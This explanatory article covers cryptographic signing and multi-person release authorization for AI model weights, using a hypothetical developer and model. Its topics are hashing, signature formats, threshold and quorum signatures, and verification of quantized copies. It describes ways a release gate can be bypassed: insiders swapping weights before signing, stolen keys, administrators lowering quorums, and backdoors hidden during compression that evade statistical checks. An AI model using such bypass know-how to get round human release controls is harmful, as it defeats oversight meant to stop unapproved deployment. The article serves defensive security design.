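# Signing keys and release authorization for AI models

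## What a signature on a model release can and cannot control

A digital signature is a short string of data that ties a file to the holder of a secret number. Anyone with the matching public number can check that the holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Software makers have used signatures for decades. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to operating systems, citing the scheme Microsoft announced in 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0. AI developers adopted signing late. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

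In release authorization, a company sets up its computers to run a new model only if it carries a valid signature, and requires several named people to take part in signing. The aim is that no model goes into use without human sign-off, whatever a single employee, an intruder or an automated process tries to do. How well this works depends mostly on the machines and procedures around the signature.

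### One release, from training to users

Suppose a developer, Calder, is training a model, C-4, on a cluster of thousands of chips. Training runs for months, and every few hours the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. Weights are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. Calder's engineers pick a late checkpoint and train it further to follow instructions. The resulting model takes up 900 gigabytes across two hundred files, which is large but not extreme. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a range of model sizes from under one gigabyte to more than a terabyte.

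An evaluation team then tests C-4 for dangerous abilities and writes a report. Three executives read the report and approve the release. An engineer submits the files to a signing system, which produces the signature. Calder then copies the files and signature to data centres in four regions, where servers load the weights into their chips' memory and begin answering users' requests.

At every step, the model's files are stored on someone's disk. Google's (2025) announcement of a software library for signing models describes a common commercial version of this path, in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it, and a third builds it into an application. The teams may work for different companies. At each handover, someone with access could slightly alter the weights or add a behaviour that appears only on particular inputs, and reading through the 900 gigabytes of numbers would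 not reveal either change.

So Calder needs a way to tell whether the files on a server in the fourth region are the files that the evaluation team tested. It can use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, so the odds that two different files match by accident are about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, states that any change to the input will almost certainly change the hash, and that nobody can feasibly construct two inputs with the same hash. The evaluators record the hash of the files they tested, and the server computes the hash of the files it received. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

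Kalu and Davis argue that checksums, hashes published beside a download, are not enough because they identify a file's content but not its publisher. An intruder who can replace C-4 on a disk can often also replace the hash stored next to it.

Signatures close that gap with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key, or signing key, is kept secret and makes signatures that the public key can check. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three methods, the oldest of which, RSA, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is n = 55 and e = 3, the private key is d = 27, and C-4's hash is 13. The signing system computes 13²⁷ mod 55, the remainder when 13²⁷ is divided by 55, and gets 7, which is the signature.

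A server that has only the public numbers 55 and 3 checks the signature 7 by computing 7³ mod 55. Since 343 = 6 × 55 + 13, the result is 13, which matches the hash of the files on its disk, so the server accepts them. If someone had altered the files so that they hashed to 14, the check would fail, and signing the new hash would require the private number 27. Anyone can work out 27 by factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys use an n at least 2,048 bits long, which nobody knows how to factor with today's computers, and real RSA also pads the hash before signing it. NIST does not expect any of the three methods to withstand a large quantum computer.

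Verifying a signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the model, but not who that holder is. NIST gives the example that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States. Calder's servers therefore need the right public key before any model arrives. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a NIST bulletin (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), calls such a preinstalled key or certificate a trust anchor. Anyone who can replace a server's trust anchor can make it accept any model they choose.

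Calder's signature covers the files as they were when the engineer submitted them. If someone swapped the weights after the evaluation and before the signing, the company signed a different model from the one the executives approved, and every later check will still pass. CoSAI warns that a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and it recommends signing as early as possible as well as at publication. The simplest fix for Calder is to show the evaluators' hash to the people who approve the release and have the signing system reject files with any other hash.

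### Signatures, encryption and access control

Signing a model does not hide it, though people often treat a signed model as protected. If a thief copies C-4 from the fourth region, the copy runs normally and its signature is still valid.

Encryption would make the stolen copy useless as long as the thief does not have the decryption key, because no one can read the files without it. It does not show whether anyone approved the model, since an engineer can encrypt an untested checkpoint as easily as a tested one. The servers also have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key must be available somewhere near where the model runs.

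Access control is the set of accounts, permissions, network barriers and locked doors that determine who can reach the files. Access control and encryption provide most of the protection against theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for a level of security that could plausibly defeat high-priority operations by the most capable state-backed attackers. A company could meet such a standard for secrecy and still let one administrator deploy an unapproved model.

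Kalu and Davis address the objection that good access control could make signatures unnecessary for public software registries, the central sites from which programmers download packages. They argue that the need for a signature depends on how many parties handle a file. In a direct handover there are two, and a signature is optional at most. A registry adds a third, and a mirror or corporate cache adds a fourth. Kalu and Davis rate signing as important when there are four parties, because the registry's controls don't cover the file after it leaves the registry.

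That argument is weaker for a company that never lets its weights leave its own data centres. Calder's files pass only through internal copies in four regions, not third-party mirrors, though Kalu and Davis count internal mirrors as an added opening for insiders. The better reason for signing inside one company is probably separation of powers. The administrators who run the access controls can usually grant themselves access, so a check that depends on keys they do not hold constrains them in a way the permission system cannot.

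### When nothing refuses unsigned files

A signature affects which models run only if a machine checks it. Even if Calder signed C-4, a server without a release gate (a technical check that refuses files lacking the required approvals) would still load an unsigned checkpoint.

Signatures that nobody depends on can be hard to verify. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, let authors upload signatures for years before dropping the feature. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reported that 1,069 different keys had made about 50,000 signatures over three years, and that only 36% of those keys allowed a meaningful check.

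*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found much the same at Hugging Face, the largest public site for AI models. Of 2.02 million changes uploaded to the sampled models in 2023, about 1,240 were signed, and 296 of those had valid signatures. Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys, so the researchers could not tell why the rest failed. These figures predate the current model-signing tools, so they are weak evidence of practice in 2026, but they still seem sound as evidence about incentives.

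Maven Central, the equivalent registry for Java, has required signatures since 2005, and publishers had signed 97.1% of its files from 2023. But only 72.9% of those signatures were valid when researchers tested them. Almost all the failures came from problems with the public key, such as its being expired or missing, though some of those keys may well have been good on the day of upload. Requiring signatures gets people to sign, but does not by itself ensure that others can verify the signatures later.

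Google proposes checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a storage hub, selects it for deployment, or uses it as the starting point for more training. CoSAI adds a check just before a machine loads the files into memory, which leaves the least time for someone to swap them. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the project behind a popular signing service, lets users either check signatures themselves or trust the hub to do it. That choice is reasonable for downloads, but in a release gate it would let anyone run an unapproved model by declining to check.

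### What signers assert, and why it is not safety

The arithmetic is the same whatever a signature is supposed to mean. Its meaning comes from the statement that the signers sign along with the hash and from the rules for using the key. Calder might sign any of these:

- C-4 came out of Calder's training run on a given date, from given inputs (origin).
- The heads of research, security and safety approved C-4 for release (approval).
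- C-4 scored below a set threshold on a test of biological-weapons knowledge (a property).

CoSAI's scheme covers claims about a model's origin and properties, as well as the basic claim that a named identity vouches for a given hash. Using signatures to show approval comes from older software practice. Cooper and colleagues note that a signing system may need two or more trusted agents to approve a request before it produces a signature. A company that wants its signature to show human sign-off has to decide explicitly that its key stands for approval. If the build system automatically signs every finished model with a key, that key can attest only to origin.

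All three statements could be true of a dangerous model. Knowing where a model came from does not show that it is safe. Executives can approve a model because they relied on a report that missed something, or because they were under pressure to ship. A low score on one test does not rule out dangers the test did not cover. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. Even Google's claim about integrity assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone tampered with C-4 during training, Calder will sign the tampered model in good faith. Cooper and colleagues list both the signing of malicious code and theft of the key as threats to a signing system.

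A signature also cannot prevent a signer from making false statements. CoSAI relies on reputation to address this, since a user who discovers that a signer lied can stop trusting that signer. This works tolerably for a library that thousands of people install and inspect over several years, but poorly for a model that could do damage in its first week in service. Even then, the signature creates a record that the signers cannot easily disown, and people who know that their names will be on the record may read the report more carefully.

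### Kinds of release

A release is any step that puts new or changed weights, or the settings that control their behavior, into use. Calder's public launch of C-4 is the obvious kind, but other kinds of release often come before a public launch.

| Kind of release | What happens | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff or automated systems run the new weights on company machines | Full in principle, though many insiders may be able to reach the machines |
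| Hosted service | Users send requests; the weights stay on servers that the developer runs or rents | High: the developer can limit, change or withdraw the model |
| Public weights | Anyone may download the files and run them | None over copies already downloaded |
| Fine-tuned update | Further training changes the weights | Full if the developer trains and hosts the update; none if outsiders retrain public weights |
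| System prompt change | Staff edit the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation | Full, but easy to make without anyone calling it a release |

Hosted releases often come in stages. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, recounts that Anthropic gave its Mythos model first to selected companies and the US government, and later offered the public a revised version, Fable 5. If Calder released C-4 in similar stages but left the weights unchanged, a gate that checked only for a valid signature would treat the second, much wider release as already approved. To prevent this, the signed statement has to name the audience as well as the files.

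When weights are public, the gate can control only the decision to publish. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines openly available weights as ones that anyone can run, fine-tune or inspect. People can do all of this without checking Calder's signature. Outsiders do modify such models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original.

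Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore their hash, so even a tiny change makes the old signature stop matching. This is useful inside Calder because each update has to go back for approval, but it also means that people cannot use a signature to trace a model's descendants outside Calder. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) starts from this weakness and looks for signs of ancestry in the weights.

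System prompts are the easiest part of a release to miss. RUSI distinguishes a model from the system around it, which includes safety filters and a deployment context, and points out that one model can underpin systems with quite different risks. A signature over C-4's weights would stay valid if an engineer deleted the safety filter or rewrote the prompt. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format that can cover several files at once through a manifest, a signed list of their hashes, so a company could include the prompt. Every edit to the prompt would then need a new approval, which would be a real burden if staff revise it every week.

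### From policy to machine enforcement

Developers already have rules about who makes release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that describes how the company decides whether to develop and deploy models. Such rules work as long as the people with access to the servers follow them. A rule like "no release without human sign-off" can also be enforced technically, by configuring the servers to run only models that the signers have approved.

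For that to hold at Calder, every machine able to run C-4 has to check the signature, including the test cluster that nobody thinks of as production. It must be impossible for one person acting alone to use the signing key, replace the public key on the servers, or turn off the check. The signed files must be the ones the evaluators tested, and must include the settings the approval assumed. The people who approve the release must review the evidence and decide for themselves, rather than using a script to approve automatically. The open question is whether a company can meet all of these conditions for each kind of release it controls, and keep meeting them when its own staff or leaders want an exception.

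## How model weights are signed and verified

C-4 consists of two hundred files, and a server needs all of them to run the model. Most contain weights. A few contain the configuration, which describes the model's structure, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Changing any file can change how the model behaves, so Calder needs a signature that covers the whole set.

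The most developed format for signing model weights is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, and the foundation published the format in June.

### From two hundred files to one signature

The software starts by hashing every file. Its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes the resulting manifest as a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.

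The software can also split a large file into pieces and hash each one separately, which lets many processor cores work at once. Without splitting, a single core has to hash the whole file, because SHA-256 processes its input 64 bytes at a time and each step needs the result of the previous one. CoSAI suggests a single hash for a small model, one hash per file for larger models, and one per piece for the largest.

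Before signing the manifest, the software puts it into canonical form, meaning a fixed order and layout, because the same information arranged differently produces a different hash. If Calder's signing system put the configuration first and a server put the weights first, the hashes would not match and a good signature would fail. The software can also compute a root hash at this stage, which is one hash for the entire list. Calder's evaluators could print the root hash at the top of their report so that the executives could approve one string instead of two hundred.

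Finally, the software signs the canonical manifest. It saves the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in a separate file that is distributed with the model, so nobody has to repackage the weights. A server still has to check that key or certificate against its trust anchor, since an intruder could supply their own key along with a signature.

Calder could instead sign each file separately, as some Linux distributions do with their packages. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that were never meant to go together. An engineer could combine C-4's weights with the system prompt from an older model, and every signature would still be valid.

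### One altered byte

A toy model has three files, each containing a single character. The table shows the first eight hexadecimal digits of each SHA-256 hash. Someone has changed the third file since Calder signed the model.

| File | Contents when signed | Hash in the signed manifest | Contents on the server | Hash the server computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 | 1 | 6b86b273 |
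| Weights, part 1 | a | ca978112 | a | ca978112 |
| Weights, part 2 | b | 3e23e816 | c | 2e7d2c03 |

The server first checks the signature on the manifest, which is valid because nobody has changed the manifest. It then hashes the three files on its disk and compares the results with the signed list. The third hash doesn't match, so the server rejects the whole model. In the usual encoding, the letters b and c differ by only one bit, but their hashes look unrelated.

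If the intruder had also edited the manifest to show 2e7d2c03, the hashes would match but the signature check would fail. Removing a file also causes a failure. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted its configuration file, and got an error on the next check. An added file is normally detected too, because the server's list then has an entry that isn't in the signed list. By default, however, the software ignores files belonging to git, the version-control system people often use to download models, so a release gate should make sure nothing loads from those paths.

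CoSAI notes that users can also check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. In a release gate, this is safe only if the server cannot load the unchecked files.

The software has default settings for signing but none for verification, because whoever runs the check has to specify whose signature to accept. CoSAI recommends comparing the signer's identity with the organization's policy before checking the files.

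### How long hashing takes

Checking the signature itself takes milliseconds at any model size. Nearly all the verification time goes into hashing the model, and published figures for that vary widely. Early documentation for Sigstore's *Model Transparency* project (2023) gave 1.8 seconds as the time to verify a 14-gigabyte model, without naming the hardware. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The slowest result took more than twenty times as long per gigabyte as Sigstore's. Differences in hash function, number of cores and disk speed probably account for most of the gap.

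At the slower rate, C-4 would take about 45 minutes. Splitting the work across 32 cores would cut that to under 90 seconds, provided the storage could deliver more than 10 gigabytes a second.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, estimates that hashing takes several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model and tens of minutes for one approaching a terabyte. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 gigabytes each. These figures are not benchmarks, and they are somewhat inconsistent, because 500 terabytes in 100 hours is about 70 seconds per 100 gigabytes. They do support the weaker claim that a company with thousands of variants can't easily re-hash all of them every day.

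Both papers propose moving the work to GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The fastest design ran 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. The largest gain came with SHA-3, a newer hash function. Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so the gain there was smaller, though hashing was still about 52 times faster on one data-centre GPU.

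A large model may nearly fill a GPU's memory, so verification should use little extra. One version of Sentry first copied the weights into a single continuous block, which doubled the memory needed. The fastest version left them in place and needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL.

The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which is about a hundredth the size of C-4. They did not test a model spread across many GPUs, as C-4 would have to be. Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory when it signs, which would defeat the purpose of keeping Calder's key in a dedicated hardware device. Calder could still use Sentry for verification, which needs only the public key, as long as the signing system computed the same tree of hashes as Sentry.

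Hashing the weights on the GPU is faster and also reduces the risk of tampering. Normally the main processor checks the weights before sending them to the GPU, so someone with access to the GPU's memory or the connection could alter them after the check. Hashing them on the GPU leaves less opportunity for this. The Intel design would also have the hardware certify that the check took place, but that depends on features that were still listed as future ones in 2025.

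### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets signers choose how to prove their identity. The simplest choice is a long-lived key. Calder creates a key pair, installs the public key on every server, and uses the private key for years. A thief who copies the private key can sign any model, from anywhere, until Calder replaces the public key on every server. The software also works with keys held in hardware devices, which are much harder to copy.

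A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or organization. A higher authority may vouch for that authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the server already trusts. Calder can then change its signing key without touching the servers, because they will accept any key whose certificate traces back to that root. A thief could still use a stolen signing key, but only until its certificate expires or Calder withdraws the certificate. The authority's own key is also a target, since a thief could use it to issue certificates in Calder's name. Calder could sign its own certificate instead, but then no one else vouches for the key, and Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage this.

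Keyless signing uses each key only once. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login provider issues a token, a signed statement of who has logged in. The signer's computer creates a new key pair and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to the login and expires within minutes. The computer signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key. An automated training pipeline can do the same with an identity from its cloud provider.

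Anyone checking the model needs to know which identity and login provider to expect. The log entry shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains good after the certificate expires.

Keyless signing leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. A thief would instead target the login by taking over an employee's account or the automated pipeline that signs for the company. Google recommends keyless signing as the default because most developers don't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. That reason is strong for volunteer projects, whose maintainers might otherwise leave a key on a laptop for years.

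The case for Sigstore is weaker for Calder. If one login is enough to sign, anyone who administers Calder's login system could probably sign as one of the executives. An insider with a valid login can still produce a signature despite the public log, which Sigstore presents as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log only helps if someone is watching it, and it would also show outsiders when Calder signs something. The software supports private copies of the Sigstore service, but Calder's own staff would then run the certificate authority and the log.

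### What to claim, and when

CoSAI's three kinds of claim cover a model's hash (integrity), how the developer made it (provenance) and its properties. Each claim names the party making it, so different parties can make different claims about the same model. Calder's training cluster could sign a statement of how it produced C-4, and the evaluation team could sign the test scores. A release gate could then require both. CoSAI argues that this makes an attack harder to hide, because the attacker has to compromise more than one party. That holds only if the parties are separate. If the same administrator controls the cluster's key and the evaluators' key, an attacker who compromises that administrator can produce both signatures.

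Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, observe that nothing on public model hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developer intended during training. A signature made only at upload would not show this either. CoSAI advises signing both when training ends and at publication. If Calder did so, it could compare the two root hashes, and a match would show that nobody changed the files in between.

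The two hashes will often differ for good reasons, because developers fine-tune models, convert them to other file formats and compress them after the main training run. Calder would then need a signed provenance claim for each step, with the hashes of its input and output. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and ranks it as the second of three levels of maturity, above signing the files alone. The third level adds structured records of how the developer built the model and automatic checks against policy. In 2025, OMS software mostly supported the first level, though the format had room for more.

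Outside a single company, the information needed for such chains is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model, and 7.1% named a training dataset. Uploaders fill in these labels themselves and don't sign them, so the share of models with any verifiable history is presumably far smaller.

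### Who signs models

NVIDIA's catalogue is the clearest case of routine signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publishing it, and users check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The catalogue also includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on these models shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. Showing that the Llama files are the ones Meta produced would take a signature from Meta.

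OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's hub, Kaggle, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle login as the identity. This would probably raise signing rates more than advice would, because authors don't have to do anything new. It also requires a lot of trust in the hub. CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, which is true when the developer signs before uploading. But if the hub both confirms the login and makes the signature, someone who controlled the hub could sign an altered model in the author's name.

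There seem to be no recent figures for how many models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found almost no signing on Hugging Face in 2023, when the site supported only signatures on individual uploads and had no stated policy on signing. For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes. Programmers who sign their work still overwhelmingly use older, long-lived keys, and only 0.02% of the signed changes used certificates of the kind that Sigstore issues.

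### Compressed copies

People who run a model on their own computers usually run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in around 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits in less memory. The person who makes the copy often has no connection to the developer. Quantization changes the weight files, so users can't verify the copy with the developer's signature on the original files.

A stranger who publishes a compressed copy of a model could sign it, but the signature would only show who published the copy. As Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, someone who had inserted a backdoor during compression could sign the result just as validly. To tie the copy to the original, a third party has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

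Software projects have used reproducible builds for years. Independent volunteers compile a program from its published source code and compare the result, byte for byte, with the version that users download. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now pass tests of this kind.

Liu and Tsai asked how many quantized models could pass such a check. They started with the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories, as of August 2026, in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. They excluded two that contained no model weights. For each of the remaining 198, they looked for four things a checker would need: the original weights, the version of the compression software, the calibration data that guided the compression, and details of the computer setup that ran it.

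None of the 198 files recorded all four items. By a generous count, 148 had their original weights and calibration data available and lacked only a full record of the software and setup. GGUF has no field for that information, which partly explains why no file had a complete record. The result measures what publishers record, and a checker willing to guess the missing details could still reproduce some of the files.

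To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Using only the publisher's description, they matched one. After supplying two more settings, they matched seven on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64 processors, the type in recent Apple computers.

One of those settings was the recipe. The publisher had stored some parts of the models more precisely than the label "4-bit" suggested, and the standard settings did not do the same. The other setting was how the processor rounds. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.4 × 1.9 + 8.8. If it rounds after each step, it gets 2.7 and then 11.5, which rounds to 12. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 11.46, which rounds to 11. Real processors differ in the same way at a much finer scale.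 Quantization stores weights in small blocks that share a scale factor, and a tiny rounding difference can lead the software to choose a different factor, which changes the stored bytes.

One compiler setting makes the rounding consistent. In a test on one model, it raised the error in predicting text by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from no change. The setting was still not the default as of September 2026. The calibration data was a bigger problem, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce it even from the same text and software. A publisher would have to release the exact calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

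Without exact matching, a checker has to decide whether a difference came from tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary rounding differences if the checker did not know which setup had produced the file. They also made a targeted change that altered the model's answers to two test prompts, and none of their three statistical tests detected it.

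Exact matching of the whole file catches any change, but checking a random sample can easily miss a small one. If someone has altered 10 of a model's million blocks, a checker who recomputes a random 1% has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% would mean recomputing roughly a quarter of the model.

Verifying a compressed model is easier for Calder than for an outsider because Calder can compress C-4 itself. Its evaluators can test the compressed version, and the signers can approve the hashes of those files, which is all the release gate needs. To detect tampering by an insider during compression, a second team could compress the signed original again with the same recorded settings and compare the results. The comparison would not detect an original designed to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, because both compressions would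 produce the same files. The evaluators would have to catch that by testing the compressed model.

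## Requiring several people to sign

If one key is enough to sign C-4, whoever controls that key can release a model alone. To prevent this, Calder could name five signers, such as the heads of research, security, safety and legal affairs and a board member, and require any three of them to approve each release. This is a 3-of-5 quorum, an example of a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of n signers must approve.

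Calder can build the quorum by giving each signer a separate key and having the servers count the signatures. Alternatively, it can split one key into five shares, so that any three holders can jointly make a single signature.

### Counting separate signatures

In the counting design, every server stores the five signers' public keys and the number of signatures required, which is three. Each signer who approves C-4 signs its manifest, and the release gate accepts the model once the manifest has valid signatures from three of the five keys.

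The gate has to count distinct keys, because one key can often make several valid signatures on the same file. If it counted signatures, one person could meet the quorum alone. In 2020 the maintainers of The Update Framework, a design for securing software updates, fixed this mistake in their code.

In *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, Porechna (2026) gives a widely used example from cryptocurrency. An account run by the software Safe releases funds once a set number of its owners have signed. Porechna adds that this protects the account only if no add-on or administrative route can bypass the count. An administrator who could lower the required number of signatures from three to one on every server could bypass Calder's count.

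### Splitting one key

The usual way to split a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person one number.

Suppose the signing key is 7 and Calder wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Calder picks a random slope, 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. The three shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can calculate the key. The first two double the first share and subtract the second, which gives 2 × 10 − 2 =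 18, or 7 modulo 11.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible keys is consistent with that point for exactly one slope. For a 3-of-5 quorum, Calder would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a quorum that requires k shares uses a curve of degree k − 1.

Calder can also issue new shares of the same key by drawing a new curve through the same secret. Shamir recommends doing this often, since a thief then can't combine a share stolen this year with one stolen last year. Some people can also hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example, the company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone. That arrangement doesn't suit a company that wants a release gate to bind its chief executive.

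Shamir proposed using the method for company cheques. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so Shamir concludes that nobody needs to protect it from inspection. It does need protection from tampering, because the quorum protects the key only in storage. While the machine signs, it holds the whole key, and anyone who has altered it to save a copy can sign alone from then on.

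### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures avoid the risk of assembling the whole signing key, even briefly. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties carry out a cryptographic operation together without ever combining the secret key in one place.

The best-documented scheme is FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in a document known as RFC 9591. It works with Schnorr signatures, whose arithmetic consists mostly of addition, so the holders can each compute part of a signature and add the parts together.

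The shares from the example above show how this works. The public key for the secret 7 is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. The first two holders, with shares 10 and 2, want to sign a manifest.

1. Each holder picks a random number to use once, called a nonce, and sends it in disguised form. The first picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 23 = 16. The second picks 5 and sends 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. A coordinator multiplies these and gets 144 mod 23 = 6.
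2. Everyone hashes the 6, the public key and the manifest to get a number called the challenge, here 3. The first holder computes 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which is 9 modulo 11. The second computes 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The multipliers 2 and −1 are the ones that recovered the key before.
3. The coordinator adds 9 and 10 and gets 8 modulo 11. The signature is the pair 6 and 8.

A server checks that 2⁸ and 6 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 3, so it accepts the signature. Someone who held the whole key, 7, and used the nonce 9 would have made the same signature, but here nobody ever computed the whole key.

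Real FROST uses numbers of about 250 bits or more. Each holder also uses two nonces and ties them to the manifest and to the other holders' messages, which blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier designs. The result can be verified as an ordinary Ed25519 signature, a common type that existing software already checks.

The specification does not cover key generation, although an appendix describes how a trusted dealer can create the key and hand out the shares. The dealer's machine then holds the whole key, so setup has the same weakness as Shamir's cheque machine. Calder could avoid this by having the five signers generate the key jointly. Connolly and colleagues also note that the specification represents the consensus of a research group and is not an official internet standard.

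### Finding out who signed

When Calder's servers count separate signatures, anyone with the list of public keys can see which three signers approved C-4. A FROST signature looks the same whichever three signers took part, so if C-4 later causes harm, an investigator would have to learn who approved it from the coordinator's records, which someone may have edited.

Hiding the signers has some value because outsiders learn less about whom to bribe or threaten. But accountability is a large part of the purpose for release decisions, and Calder can keep a list of separate signatures private. A company that prefers a joint signature should have each signer separately sign a record of their approval.

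Porechna describes a third arrangement, in which one complete key sits inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. The device signs after checking that enough people have approved. This is often practical, but anyone who can make the device misuse its key can get a signature without the approvals.

| | Separate signatures, counted | One key, split among holders | One key in an HSM that checks approvals |
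|---|---|---|---|
| What the server checks | Several signatures against a list of keys | One ordinary signature | One ordinary signature |
| Can one compromised part sign alone? | No | No, if no dealer ever held the whole key | Yes, the HSM |
| Does the signature show who approved? | Yes | No | No |
| What changes with a new signature method | Each signer's key, one at a time | The protocol and everyone's shares | The key in the HSM |

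Every design that Porechna surveys fails to do at least one of three things: produce an ordinary signature, prevent anyone from signing alone, and let a company change signature methods without rebuilding the quorum. Calder can easily give up the ordinary signature, because it runs its own servers and can program them to count signatures. Ordinary signatures matter when a company can't change the software that checks them, as with a cryptocurrency that accepts only one signature per payment. A split key makes more sense for models that Calder publishes, because outsiders may use software designed to check a single signature.

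### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Quantum computers further strengthen the case for counting separate signatures. A large one could break Schnorr signatures as well as RSA. NIST's main replacement is ML-DSA, whose signing procedure is much harder to share among several people. A signer produces a candidate signature, runs tests to check whether it would reveal anything about the secret key, and starts again if it would. One of those tests uses part of the secret key, so people who hold only shares of the key have to run it together without revealing their shares, which can take many rounds of messages.

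*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) compares the main designs. One called Quorus needs 16 to 29 rounds of messages per signature, while the designs with few rounds work only for a handful of signers. The paper's own scheme selects nonces in advance, keeping only those for which the awkward test cannot fail, about 32% of them. Signing then takes one round with trusted hardware, or two without. The version without trusted hardware needs at least 2k − 1 participants for a quorum of k, so it could support a 3-of-5 quorum but not a 2-of-2.

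The drawback of this speed is that each signature leaks a little information about the key. Kao and Chang calculate that an attacker could recover the key after about a billion signatures, and they require a new key after about 16,000 because of a second leak. At ten releases a day, Calder would take more than four years to reach that limit. The more serious concern is that their argument for security below the limit relies partly on a model of the leak. Without the model, they can only prove security well below the intended strength.

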